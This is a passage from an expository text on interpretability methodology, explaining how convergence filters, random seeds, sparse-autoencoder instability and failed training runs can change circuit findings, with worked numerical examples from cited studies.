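A model normally converts its running total into a prediction only after the last layer. The *logit lens* applies the same conversion after every layer, which gives a series of provisional predictions. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) defines the *settling layer* as the earliest layer from which the top prediction stays equal to the final one. The settling depth is that layer's number divided by the last layer's number. In a model with layers numbered 0 to 11, a token that settles at layer 8 has a settling depth of 8/11, or 0.73.

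Every token has settled by the last layer, because there the definition compares the final prediction with itself. A filter therefore needs an earlier cut-off, such as 0.75 of the model's depth. On every token that passes, the lens's top prediction stays the same through the last quarter of the layers. The filter has removed all the tokens on which a late component changed the top prediction, so a circuit analysis of the remaining tokens will make late components seem only to strengthen a prediction that earlier layers have already produced.

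The definition also ignores how strongly the model favours its top prediction. Suppose a layer gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and the final layer gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The top prediction has already settled, but the distribution has not. A common measure of the difference between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they are identical. Here it is

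0.60 × ln(0.60/0.99) + 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.01) = 1.18 nats

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. A filter based on the top token would keep this case, while one that required a divergence below 0.1 would drop it.

The model may also not use a decoded prediction. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite the top token at layer 10, and that information the model needs later may never appear as a top token. The same token may pass a filter under one lens and fail it under another. The *tuned lens*, for example, adds a learned correction for each layer. In an experiment in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), the logit lens greatly underestimated the probability of frequent tokens in early layers, while the tuned lens gave them about the same average probability as the final layer did.

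#### Instruction-tuned models settle later

In *The Convergence Gap*, Zhou (2026) compared six language models with versions of the same models tuned to follow instructions. At each layer, Zhou measured the KL divergence between the prediction decoded from that layer and the model's final prediction. The instruction-tuned versions stayed further from their final predictions until later in the network.

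A difference in the tuned models' final confidence could explain this result, so Zhou matched tokens by the confidence and spread of the final prediction and by the margin between its top two candidates. Matching kept at least 79.6% of the tokens and left a gap of 0.425 nats with the logit lens and 0.762 nats with the tuned lens. In a check that made no comparison with the final prediction, the tuned models' top prediction changed more often in the remaining layers, which supports the same conclusion.

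The prompt format accounts for part of the gap. Zhou ran the same text through four of the pairs with and without the chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins for a tuned model. The gap from the original model was 1.181 nats with the template and 0.549 without it. On text written by the original models, the template's effect was smaller and its confidence interval included zero.

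Applying the same settling threshold to both versions of a model will therefore probably drop more tokens from the tuned version, and even more if the prompts use the chat template. Differences between the resulting circuits could then come from the filter as well as the training.

The tokens that drop out are also likely to involve the parts of the network that instruction tuning changed. When Zhou replaced the late MLPs in five original models with those from their tuned versions, late divergence rose by an average of 0.34 nats. The opposite replacement lowered it by 0.51 nats. Random changes of matched size had almost no effect. In a follow-up with different settings, replacing the tuned models' late MLPs still had a clear effect, but the increase in the original models shrank to 0.07 nats, and its interval included zero. The evidence that late MLPs contribute to late settling is therefore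 stronger for the tuned models.

#### Rare and common tokens

A settling filter could also change the mix of rare and common tokens. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, many of the tuned lens's top predictions from early layers were frequent tokens. When the model's final choice is a rare token, it must replace any frequent token ranked first in an earlier layer. This suggests, but does not show, that rare tokens tend to settle later.

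If common tokens settle earlier, a cut-off on settling depth would shift a mixed set of prompts towards them, even though the rule doesn't use token frequency.

A convergence filter that removes mostly rare tokens would not necessarily hide a separate mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits for rare and common tokens in Pythia models on a copying task. The model reads a sequence of unrelated tokens, then sees the start of the sequence again and has to continue it, so after "A B C D … A B C" it should predict "D". The circuits for rare tokens were larger, but they found no reliable evidence that the models copied rare and common tokens by different computations. On this task, such a filter would probably change the list of edges more than the explanation of how the model copies.

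### States that settle in looped models

A *looped model* applies the same block of layers several times before it makes a prediction. If another pass through the block would leave the internal state unchanged, the state has reached a *fixed point*. Reaching a fixed point is closer to the mathematical meaning of convergence than settling across the layers of an ordinary model, because a looped model repeats the same operation.

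Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, measure the change in a token's state *h* from one loop to the next relative to the size of the state:

relative change at loop *r* = ‖*h*ᵣ − *h*ᵣ₋₁‖ / ‖*h*ᵣ₋₁‖

A token has converged from loop *r* if this change stays below 2% at loop *r* and at every later observed loop. For example, if the change is 5% at loop 2, then 1.5%, 3%, 1% and 0.5% at the next four loops, it first falls below 2% at loop 3, but the token converges only at loop 5 because the change exceeds 2% again at loop 4. In Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, tokens in the same text converged at different depths. Those depths correlated only weakly with token position (rank correlation 0.14), so choosing tokens at the same position would not ensure that they had converged equally.

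Small changes between loops do not guarantee a fixed point. A state that grows by 1% in every loop always passes the 2% rule, but after 100 loops it is 2.7 times as large. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo et al., 2026) reports that in a model called Ouro, the change from one loop to the next became small, yet the state kept drifting and never reached a fixed point. The paper also describes untrained models whose states grew without limit while their cosine similarity suggested convergence, because each new contribution became too small relative to the state to change its direction much.

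#### Why one study finds 0.02% unsettled and another 10%

Blayney and colleagues ran Huginn for 128 loops on a test set of school mathematics problems. They counted a token as having reached a fixed point if its state had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the final state in at least 90% of the loops. Only about 0.02% of tokens failed to meet this criterion, and most of those oscillated or drifted steadily.

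The share of unsettled tokens depended on the *system prompt*, the general instructions that come before a question. It rose to 0.14% with a long prompt describing the model as a thoughtful assistant. An equally long prompt of padding tokens gave 0.05%, so length alone does not explain the increase. Blayney and colleagues chose their thresholds by looking at plots, and they warn that the exact percentages vary considerably with the thresholds. But unsettled tokens were rare at every setting they tried, and the long prompt always produced more of them.

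The amount of data removed also depends on whether researchers drop single tokens or whole problems. Without a system prompt, 0.76% of the problems contained at least one unsettled token, and with the long system prompt 2.81% did. Dropping those whole problems removes a share of the data at least 20 times as large as dropping only the unsettled tokens.

In *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, Logan (2026) found that about 10% of tokens were still changing at loop eight in a 57-million-parameter model trained with an average of eight loops. A token counted as still changing if the KL divergence between its predictions at successive loops was above 0.001. The table shows what would happen if researchers dropped those tokens. The last column applies the limit on the selection gap from the previous section.

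| Loop | Still changing | Retention rate | Largest possible shift in an average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 72.7% | 27.3% | 1.63 standard deviations |
| 7 | 33.0% | 67.0% | 0.70 |
| 8 | 10.0% | 90.0% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1.4% | 98.6% | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.03 |

The two studies are compatible. Blayney and colleagues tested whether a token's state settles at all within a long run, while Logan tested whether the prediction had settled by a particular loop. By loop 16, Logan's figure had also fallen to 0.1%. The models, quantities and thresholds also differ, so neither percentage is a general estimate of how many tokens fail to converge.

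"Still changing" is also a strict label here. The model's average prediction loss was 3.202 at loop eight and 3.203 at loop 16, so the changes after loop eight made almost no difference to its overall performance.

Some types of token settled later than others. Logan also let each token stop as soon as its prediction had stabilised. On web text, spaces stopped after an average of 3.58 loops, numerals after 3.81, punctuation after 4.16 and words after 4.25. These averages must come from a looser threshold than 0.001, because at 0.001, 96% of tokens were still changing at loop four. In a smaller model trained on simple stories, numerals stopped last. Both models are small, and the web-text model was trained only once, so the order may not carry over to other models. But in these two, a filter that keeps only tokens that settle early would remove a larger share of words than of spaces in the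 web-text model, and a larger share of numerals than of other tokens in the story model.

*Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) uses "fixed point" in a different sense, to mean that a model ends up repeating one token forever. The study repeatedly fed models their own most probable next token, with only the last two tokens as context, and measured the share of runs that ended this way. In one model, a nine-token chat template reduced the share from 0.948 to zero. A different nine-token prefix raised it in two models and lowered it in four. The same prefix can therefore make one model pass a convergence rule and another fail it. This structure largely disappeared with longer contexts, so the results do not show how models process ordinary prompts.

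### Estimates that settle

The scores that researchers use to find a circuit may not have converged either. EAP-IG averages gradients over several blends of the contrast prompt and the clean prompt, and the average can change with more blends. Researchers might keep only the scores that change by less than 0.05 when the number of blends doubles.

Suppose two invented edges, P and Q, each have a true score of 1. P produces its whole effect between 46% and 56% of the way from the contrast prompt to the clean prompt, and Q between 41% and 44%. The gradient is constant within these ranges and zero elsewhere. The blends are evenly spaced, so five of them lie at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%.

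| Number of blends | Estimated score of edge P | Estimated score of edge Q |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Researchers who compare five blends with ten drop edge P because its score changed, although the new score is correct. They keep edge Q, whose score is stable but completely wrong. This filter tends to remove edges that act like switches, which may be the most interesting ones, and it misses the narrowest switches altogether.

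Dropping a case because the estimate has not settled is different from dropping it because the model has not. An unsettled estimate is a measurement problem, since the number of blends does not affect the model. Researchers can usually fix it by adding blends or patching the edge exactly, and then keep the case. More precise measurement cannot make an ordinary model settle at an earlier layer. Late settling there is part of the behaviour the mechanism claim is supposed to explain, so dropping late-settling cases narrows the claim. Looped models are less clear-cut, because running more loops settles most tokens but also means analysing a longer computation than the original one.

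### How 90% retention can remove a whole mechanism

Suppose researchers analyse 1,000 tokens at loop eight and drop the 100 that are still changing. Suppose also that head A is equally active on all the tokens, while head B is active only on the 100 dropped ones. The circuit includes every head with an average score above 0.05.

| | All 1,000 tokens | 900 settled tokens | 100 unsettled tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
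| Average score of head A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average score of head B | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| **Circuit** | **A and B** | **A** | **A and B** |

The filter keeps 90% of the tokens but removes all the evidence for head B, whose average score falls from 0.06 to zero. As with a correctness filter, tests of faithfulness and stability on the retained tokens would not reveal the loss.

Removing the filter might not be enough to find head B. If the threshold were 0.10 instead of 0.05, head B's average score over all tokens would still be too low. Researchers would find it only by analysing the unsettled tokens separately, where it scores 0.60, higher than head A.

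A filter can remove mostly one kind of token while only slightly changing the overall make-up of the data. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 tokens are content words, such as nouns and verbs, and the filter removes 80 of them as unsettled, along with 20 of the other 600 tokens. The share of content words drops only from 40% to 36%, yet they make up 80% of the removed tokens. Comparing the retained tokens with the excluded ones shows this difference much more clearly than comparing the retained tokens with the full set.

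These filters can retain tokens that the model gets wrong, because none of the four kinds uses the correct answer. The settling layer, for example, is found by comparing early predictions with the model's final prediction, so a token passes if the model settles early on a wrong answer. In the agent experiment, the agent answered 23 of the 100 questions wrong in all ten runs.

Researchers still have good reasons to use convergence filters. If a looped model's state is still changing, an edge's score may depend on the loop at which they measure it, and averaging over such cases can combine different stages of one computation. A filter also makes sense when the claim is about settled states, such as what a looped model does once it has reached a fixed point, but researchers then have to state that the claim is limited to those states.

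### Testing what a convergence filter changes

Researchers can check how far their result depends on a convergence filter in six steps:

1. State what has to settle, over what sequence, within what tolerance and by what point. Also state whether the filter removes tokens, prompts, runs or edges.
2. Repeat the analysis with several tolerances, including no filter at all, and record the retention rate and the circuit each time. In Logan's model, moving the cut-off from loop eight to loop seven would reduce retention from 90% to 67%, so a result based on a single cut-off could be fragile.
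3. Analyse the excluded cases separately with the same method. If there are few of them, collect more to reduce the noise.
4. Compare the excluded and retained cases by token type, frequency, prompt family, length and accuracy.
5. Remove the same number of cases at random, several times. The filter matters only if it changes the circuit more than random removal does.
6. Report the raw and filtered results side by side.

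*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did much of this with questions that combine up to four facts, such as one asking for the capital of the country where a certain author was born. According to one hypothesis, a model works out the intermediate facts (here, the country) in earlier layers and the final answer in later ones. Liu and colleagues tested this order by taking a hidden state from each layer, inserting it into another prompt and letting the model continue the text. If the continuation named the country, they counted the country as decodable at that layer.

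Continuations from early layers are often close to random, and random text can name a well-known country by chance. Liu and colleagues therefore discarded the 90% of continuations least similar to the question, once across the whole dataset (the global filter) and once within each question (the local filter). They had also tried weaker filters, which left the overall pattern largely unchanged. Their filters remove noisy readings rather than unsettled cases, but the comparison works the same way. The table shows the average earliest layer at which a fact became decodable in Llama 3 8B, for questions with four facts that the model answered correctly.

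| Fact and position in the question | No filter | Global filter | Local filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First intermediate fact, at the subject | 5.61 | 5.93 | 5.88 |
| Final answer, at the subject | 4.64 | 10.26 | 6.98 |
| Final answer, at the last token | 4.24 | 5.76 | 5.10 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that the final answer was decodable at the last token before the first intermediate fact was decodable at the subject. This order holds in all three columns, which is evidence against a strict sequence, but the lead shrinks from 1.37 layers without a filter to 0.17 with the global one. At the subject token, the final answer becomes decodable about one layer before the intermediate fact without a filter, but more than four layers after it with the global filter. Reporting only one of these columns could have led to a different conclusion about the subject token.

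The similarity filter may also discard early signs of the answer along with the noise, because a continuation about the final answer may have little in common with the wording of the question. The results for the other model, GPT-J, also limit the conclusion. On questions with four facts, its final answer appeared at the last token several layers after the first intermediate fact appeared at the subject, with or without a filter. However, GPT-J had answered only 42 such questions correctly.

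Liu and colleagues also counted how often the order was reversed in individual questions. For Llama 3, it was reversed in 70% of the 116 four-fact questions in which both facts were decodable. If these 116 were among the 275 that the model answered correctly, as in the main analysis, the share among all 275 could be anywhere from 29% to 87%.

They also analysed failed questions separately. When the model could state each fact correctly on its own but still gave the wrong final answer, facts from later in the chain were decodable less often. This pattern supports their explanation that the model had not recalled those facts strongly enough, and they could not have found it by analysing only successes.

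None of these studies compares circuits found with and without a convergence filter while holding everything else fixed. That such a filter can change a circuit is therefore an inference, based on the fact that settling varies with the type of token and prompt, and circuits can too. Some indirect evidence suggests that the effect will sometimes be small. In their copying experiment, Bayat Makou and colleagues found different circuits for rare and common tokens but no reliable evidence of different computations, so a filter that changes the mix of tokens may change the edges but not the mechanism. Blayney and colleagues found that, on the problem where Huginn's state oscillated most, its layers distributed attention in broadly the same way from loop to loop, though this measure is too coarse to show whether individual edges changed.

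A direct test would score every edge on every prompt for one looped model and one task. It would then build circuits of equal size from the settled prompts, the unsettled prompts, and many random subsets matching each group in size. If the settled and unsettled circuits overlap as much as the random ones do, the filter is harmless for that task. If they overlap less, researchers would still need a transfer test to tell whether the mechanism differs or only the edges do.

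## Repeating the analysis across seeds

A circuit that still appears with new prompts, new templates and a looser filter may depend on random choices elsewhere in the study. A *seed* is the number that fixes a random choice. An interpretability study can involve three kinds of random choice, so "the result held over five seeds" could describe three different experiments.

| What the seed controls | What stays fixed | What agreement between seeds supports |
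|---|---|---|
| The sample of prompts | The model and the method | The estimate is precise enough |
| Random steps in the analysis method | The model and the prompts | The method gives repeatable results |
| The model's training, such as its initial weights and the order of its data | The architecture, the training data and the method | The mechanism recurs in retrained models |

Méloux and colleagues measured sampling noise by varying the sample of prompts. EAP-IG has no random step, so rerunning it on the same prompts would give the same circuit and add no evidence. Neither kind of repetition gives information about other models. Most of the results on indirect object identification described so far come from one set of weights, the released version of GPT-2 small. When several groups find overlapping circuits in it, they have replicated a finding about that one model.

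One seed can also control two sources of randomness, as in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), where it set both the initial weights of the analysis tool and the data samples. Training runs with two different seeds gave similar results, so one comparison checked both sources. If the results had differed, the researchers would have needed more runs to find out which source was responsible.

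### Method seeds and sparse autoencoders

An analysis method's random seed matters most when the method involves training. For example, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder* to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few features, which are directions in activation space, from a large dictionary. Training starts from random weights, so two autoencoders trained on the same model and data can learn different dictionaries. If researchers build a circuit from these features instead of attention heads, a new seed can change which features are available.

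To compare two dictionaries, researchers calculate the cosine similarity between every feature direction in one and every direction in the other. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses two counts:

- The *fraction paired* is the share of features whose closest counterpart has a similarity above 0.7.
- *Shared features* have to meet a stricter rule. Each autoencoder has one set of weights that detects features and another that writes them back. A one-to-one matching must pair the same two features on both sets of weights, with both similarities above 0.7.

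The study also excludes features whose detecting and writing directions barely align, because these have usually collapsed during training. An agreement figure is hard to interpret unless researchers state this eligibility rule.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in their initial weights. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. TopK autoencoders, which keep only the *k* most active features for each input, depended more on the seed than an older type did, even at the same sparsity.

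The 30% figure depends on how the autoencoder is trained. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable across seeds when *k* was 64, 56% when it was 128 and almost none when it was 256, all after training on a billion tokens. For the two smaller values, stability also rose with the amount of training data. Six statistics from a single run partly predicted which features would recur. At *k* = 64, they ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone. This could help researchers who can train only one autoencoder decide which features to distrust.

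Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. Unstable features had little effect individually, and many responded to rare surface patterns in the text. But together they described low-dimensional spaces that recurred across seeds, so low agreement between seeds does not mean that the unstable features are noise.

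For example, suppose the model uses a three-dimensional space, and the first autoencoder describes it with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The second uses (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), which are also perpendicular unit vectors. Each direction's closest match in the other set has a similarity of 2/3, just below the threshold of 0.7. The two autoencoders share no features by this measure, although they describe the same space.

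A claim about a single feature is therefore much more sensitive to the method's seed than a claim about the space the feature belongs to. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error. They also warn that differences between types of autoencoder may be smaller than differences between two seeds of the same type, and that few published comparisons have checked this rigorously.

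### When the edges change but the vector does not

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, use features from sparse autoencoders to *steer* models, which means adding vectors to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Their method has four steps:

1. Connect two features in successive analysed layers if both are active on a prompt and their directions have a cosine similarity above 0.10.
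2. Score each connection by how much more often it appears on prompts that show the target behaviour than on contrasting prompts.
3. Keep the 30 connections with the highest scores.
4. In each layer, average the directions of the features that remain. The result is that layer's steering vector.

The stability test covered two behaviours in Gemma-2-2B, toxic text and sycophancy, defined here as the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion. In this test, described as "across seeds", each seed draws a new set of example prompts, and the same published autoencoders are used throughout. The results therefore concern prompt sampling and not the 30% agreement that Paulo and Belrose found between autoencoders trained with different seeds.

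| Agreement between two resamples | Toxicity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index of the edges | 0.765 | 0.579 |
| Jaccard index of the features, averaged over layers | 0.861 | 0.622 |
| Cosine similarity of the steering vectors, averaged over layers | 0.898 | 0.969 |

The sycophancy circuits share fewer edges than the toxicity circuits, but their steering vectors are more similar. Averaging explains how the vectors can be so similar. Suppose two sets of 20 features have 15 in common. If all the feature directions are perpendicular, the averages of the two sets have a cosine similarity of 0.75. If every pair of directions instead has a cosine similarity of 0.1, the similarity between the averages rises to 0.92, because the features that differ still push the averages in roughly the same direction.

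These results support the claim that this procedure yields a consistent steering vector. Each behaviour also fell by a similar amount in both resamples. The results give much weaker support to the claim that particular edges produce sycophancy. Quoting only the vector similarity would make the circuit look more reproducible than it is.

Two resamples also give only one pair to compare. When Saadatinia and colleagues compared random resplits with the circuit from their original split, the overlap was lower. The edge index was 0.429 for toxicity and 0.224 for sycophancy, and the vector similarities were 0.827 and 0.767. The vectors were still more stable than the edges, but two draws are too few to say how stable either is.

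### Attention heads in retrained models

Varying the remaining kind of seed, the training seed, tests whether a mechanism is a regular product of training or an accident of one run. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, a study from the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, Bali, Stanley and colleagues trained more than 1,200 small language models in 26 configurations that differed in depth, number of heads, the presence of MLPs and the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights). They trained each configuration with two, four or eight layers 50 times, and the largest, a 12-layer model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, five times.

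Head 3 in one model need not correspond to head 3 in another, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Bali and colleagues therefore looked for the best match:

1. Run both models on the same 100 prompts. For each head, record how much attention every token pays to every earlier token and to itself.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between these attention patterns for a head in the first model and each head in the same layer of the second. Average it over the prompts.
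3. Keep the highest average. This is how well the head matches anything in the second model.
4. Repeat for all the other training runs and average the results. This is the head's stability.

In an eight-layer model, average head stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable in deeper models, and the gap between the most and least stable layers widened as models got deeper. Letting a head match a head in any layer raised the scores only slightly, and most of the best matches came from the same or a similar depth.

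Training with AdamW, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, produced more stable heads than training with Adam in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLPs. Accuracy in predicting text stayed nearly the same. Bali and colleagues suggest that AdamW helps because it limits how much the weights grow, since layers with larger query weights (which help determine where a head attends) tended to be less stable.

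Stability also depends on the prompts, and it fell sharply when Bali and colleagues lengthened them from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens in longer prompts, but part of the decline may come from the measure. In these models, the first token can attend only to itself, so all heads agree perfectly on it, and this agreement counts for more in a short prompt. Taking the best of several matches also raises the score, and a layer with 16 heads offers twice as many candidates as one with eight. A stability of 0.70 is therefore useful for comparing similar layers on the same prompts but has little meaning by itself.

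The model's running total was more stable than the heads. Bali and colleagues measured it with a different index, so the sizes of the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, retrained models could plausibly arrive at similar overall representations through different heads.

They also report that unstable heads become more important to the model's predictions in later layers, although the correlations within each layer were small and noisy. If the trend holds, discarding heads that do not recur across seeds would remove some important ones.

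### What it means for a mechanism to recur

A mechanism can recur in some respects but not others. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) lists five such respects: what a component does, where it is, when it develops during training, how it interacts with other components, and whether it occupies a similar region of weight space.

Trott tested two of these, timing and position, on *1-back attention*, in which a head attends from each token to the one just before it. For a text of *n* tokens, a head's score is

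*R* = (attention from token 2 to token 1 + … + attention from token *n* to token *n* − 1) / (*n* − 1)

A score of 1 means that the head always attends only to the previous token. Trott calculated this score on ten English stories for Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training seeds per size and 16 points during training for each seed.

In every size of model, strong 1-back attention tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. A single curve that used only the training step explained 95% of the variation in the highest score of any head. In larger models, this attention emerged somewhat earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. The position of the strongest head varied much more than the timing, between seeds and between sizes. The results for position also changed when Trott measured 1-back attention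 in another way.

The general claim that Pythia models develop a head that attends to the previous token is therefore well supported, but a more specific claim, such as that this head is in layer 3, may hold for only one training run. Trott notes that an attention pattern is necessary but not sufficient evidence of a head's function. The same caution applies to the matches that Bali and colleagues found. Neither study shows that a complete circuit recurs, which would require finding and testing the circuit separately in each retrained model.

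A circuit can correctly describe how one model works even if no other model has it. Failure to recur only rules out extending that description to other models. Bali and colleagues warn that circuits may be "stochastic artifacts" if nobody has tested them across training runs. That warning is too strong if it means that such circuits are wrong.

### Training runs that fail

Researchers normally exclude training runs that end in a poor model. This is another convergence filter, applied to training runs and usually based on how well the final model predicts text.

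Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained eight models with the GPT-2 small architecture that differed only in their initial weights and the order of the data. He judged convergence by *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. He set no exact cut-off, but counted five models as converged because there was a clear gap between their perplexity and that of the other three. The table compares the models on perplexity and two internal measures. "Legibility" is how well a unit's weights identify the inputs that drive it most strongly, and "directions in use" is an estimate of how many dimensions the early layers use.

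| Run | Perplexity | Legibility | Directions in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five converged runs | 19.0–19.7 | 33.6–38.4 | 98–107 |
| First excluded run | 21.6 | 48.7 | 46 |
| Second excluded run | 24.4 | 40.7 | 41 |
| Third excluded run | 39.5 | 49.2 | 30 |

All three failed models were more legible than any of the good ones. They used fewer than half as many directions as the good models, and a model that represents less variety may be easier to read. Choosing the five most legible runs would have kept all three failures and dropped three good models.

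Oskin avoided this by separating the runs on quality alone before calculating any legibility scores. He also published the excluded runs' results, so readers can calculate the selection gap. Average legibility is 35.5 for the converged runs and 39.5 for all eight, a gap of −4.0. The filter lowers the average, which is some reassurance that he did not choose it to improve the result.

The failure rate can be a finding. In an earlier paper, *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026), five of nine ordinary runs converged. Oskin then tried two ways of imposing a particular internal geometry on the model. Only two of eight runs converged when he added this requirement to the training objective, but seven of eight did when he built a fixed rotation into the network. Comparing only the models that converged would have hidden most of the difference between the two approaches. For this reason, he did not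 repair failed runs, and he reported the convergence rate separately from the averages.

That paper screened runs by perplexity and by the number of directions in use at the end of the network, because a model can collapse internally while its perplexity looks normal. But the number of directions in use is also one of the paper's results. The filter removes runs that collapse on this measure before they can lower the reported average, so the average is partly a product of the filter. The later paper's filter avoids this problem.

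Failure rates of three in eight or four in nine are high. Oskin attributes them to a training recipe without the usual stabilising techniques. Oskin also cites a seed study in which about one run in 25 was an outlier across several model sizes, rising to one in five at 410 million parameters. Those outliers finished training, so a researcher could easily include one in an analysis without noticing.

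### Reporting a rate instead of a run

Some networks fit their training data early but start to answer new problems correctly only much later, and quite suddenly. This is called *grokking*, and researchers have often described it from a single run. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) instead measured how often it happened. He trained a model with 11,856 parameters on arithmetic with remainders, such as 7 + 5 = 2 when only the last digit is kept. A run counted as grokking if its accuracy on unseen problems reached 70%. All runs began from the same pretrained weights, so the seed affected only the selection and order of the training examples.

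Results from a few runs, or from a single training set size, could be misleading. On one task with 2,000 training examples, none of three pilot runs grokked, but three of ten did in a larger test. On another task, the model failed in all ten runs when trained on about 8% of the possible problems, which made it look unable to learn the task. It succeeded in all five runs when trained on 40%.

Fixing the seed did not make the outcome reproducible either. Changing the number of processor threads, which alters only the order in which a computer adds numbers, changed whether the model grokked for 49 of 300 seeds. Switching from a CPU to a GPU changed it for 19 of 100. In both cases the overall rate of grokking stayed about the same, because about as many runs began to grok as ceased to. The larger test showed no sign that the GPU suppressed grokking, which Ootani had at first suspected from single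 runs.

Retraining can change the algorithm a network learns as well as its accuracy, which matters for claims about mechanism. Ootani cites earlier work in which networks trained on the same kind of arithmetic split between two methods, known as the "clock" and the "pizza". A study of only one network would have found one method and could easily have presented it as the way networks do this task.

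### What five out of five shows

Suppose researchers train five models and find the same mechanism in all of them. If a share *p* of all such training runs produces the mechanism, the chance of finding it in five out of five is *p*⁵. The lower end of a 95% confidence interval is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

*p* = 0.025^(1/5) = 0.48

A mechanism that appears in barely half of all runs could still appear in five out of five. The lower bound on the share of runs with the mechanism rises slowly as more runs are added.

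| Runs, all with the mechanism | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 29% |
| 5 | 48% |
| 9 | 66% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 50 | 93% |

The same calculation works for absences. Ootani's pilot result of zero out of three is compatible with any rate up to 71%.

The bound covers only runs that pass the convergence filter. If three of eight runs failed the filter and the mechanism appeared in the other five, the 48% bound applies only to converged runs. Counting the failed runs as lacking the mechanism gives five out of eight, which lowers the bound to 24%. The bound is also limited to the architecture and training data that all the runs share. And if the researchers discovered the mechanism in the first model and then looked for it in the others, only the other four runs test whether it recurs, which lowers the bound to 40%.

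### Why more prompts cannot replace more models

The standard error formula for prompts drawn from several templates also applies here, with models in place of templates. Suppose the average effect of a type of head varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.10, and its effect within a model varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.50. One model with 10,000 prompts then has a standard error of 0.100, although counting only the variation between prompts would give 0.005. Five models with 200 prompts each have a standard error of 0.047, with a tenth as many prompts in total.

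Researchers comparing models should use the same prompts and method seed for all of them, and judge any difference between models against the sampling noise within a single model.

### When retraining is too expensive

Few groups can train even one large language model, let alone several with different seeds, but many claims do not require it. A claim about how a particular deployed model reaches its answers concerns only that set of weights, so the relevant checks are repeating the analysis with different prompt seeds and different method seeds. Both take much less compute than retraining, so there is little reason to leave them out of a study of a large model.

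The wording of a claim should match the evidence. Analyzing one model is enough to support "In the released GPT-2 small, these heads copy the indirect object's name." But "Transformers learn to identify indirect objects with name-copying heads" is a claim about training, and analyzing one model can only show that transformers can learn to do this.

Between these two, researchers can use models that others have already retrained. Finding a mechanism in all nine of the public seeds that Trott used for each Pythia size raises the lower bound to 66%. Finding it in models from different families, such as GPT-2 and Gemma, is also useful evidence of breadth. But these models differ in architecture, data and training recipe as well as in seed, so if one lacks the mechanism, the comparison cannot show why. Small retrained models are another option, though Bali and colleagues found that stability changed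 with depth, so a rate measured in an eight-layer model may not apply to one with 80 layers.

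## Testing whether two different circuits are one mechanism

Resampling prompts, changing templates, loosening a filter or changing a seed can each produce a circuit with different edges. This affects a claim about mechanism only if the circuits also compute the answer differently. Counting shared edges can't show whether they do, so researchers have to run each circuit on the other's prompts and intervene on what the two share.

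### Why edge overlap can mislead

A model may contain several routes that can each produce the answer alone. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for such alternatives in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They found one circuit by optimisation, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. They tested each circuit by setting all edges outside it to zero. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, a Jaccard index of 0.041, yet both chose the right name every time. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges.

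A few shared edges can be enough to produce most of the behavior. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one of 20 such circuits, only 11 appeared in all of them. When Chen and colleagues ran a circuit of only those 11 edges, it still chose the right name more than 90% of the time.

They then found that three edges were enough for 86.7% accuracy. These edges run from the input to the first MLP, then to head 10.7, then to the output. Removing them from the circuits already found reduced average accuracy to 52.3%, close to guessing between two names, and a new search that excluded them found no circuit above 80% accuracy. But separate searches for each name order found sparse, accurate circuits that avoided all three edges, so the edges had seemed indispensable only because the prompts mixed the two orders.

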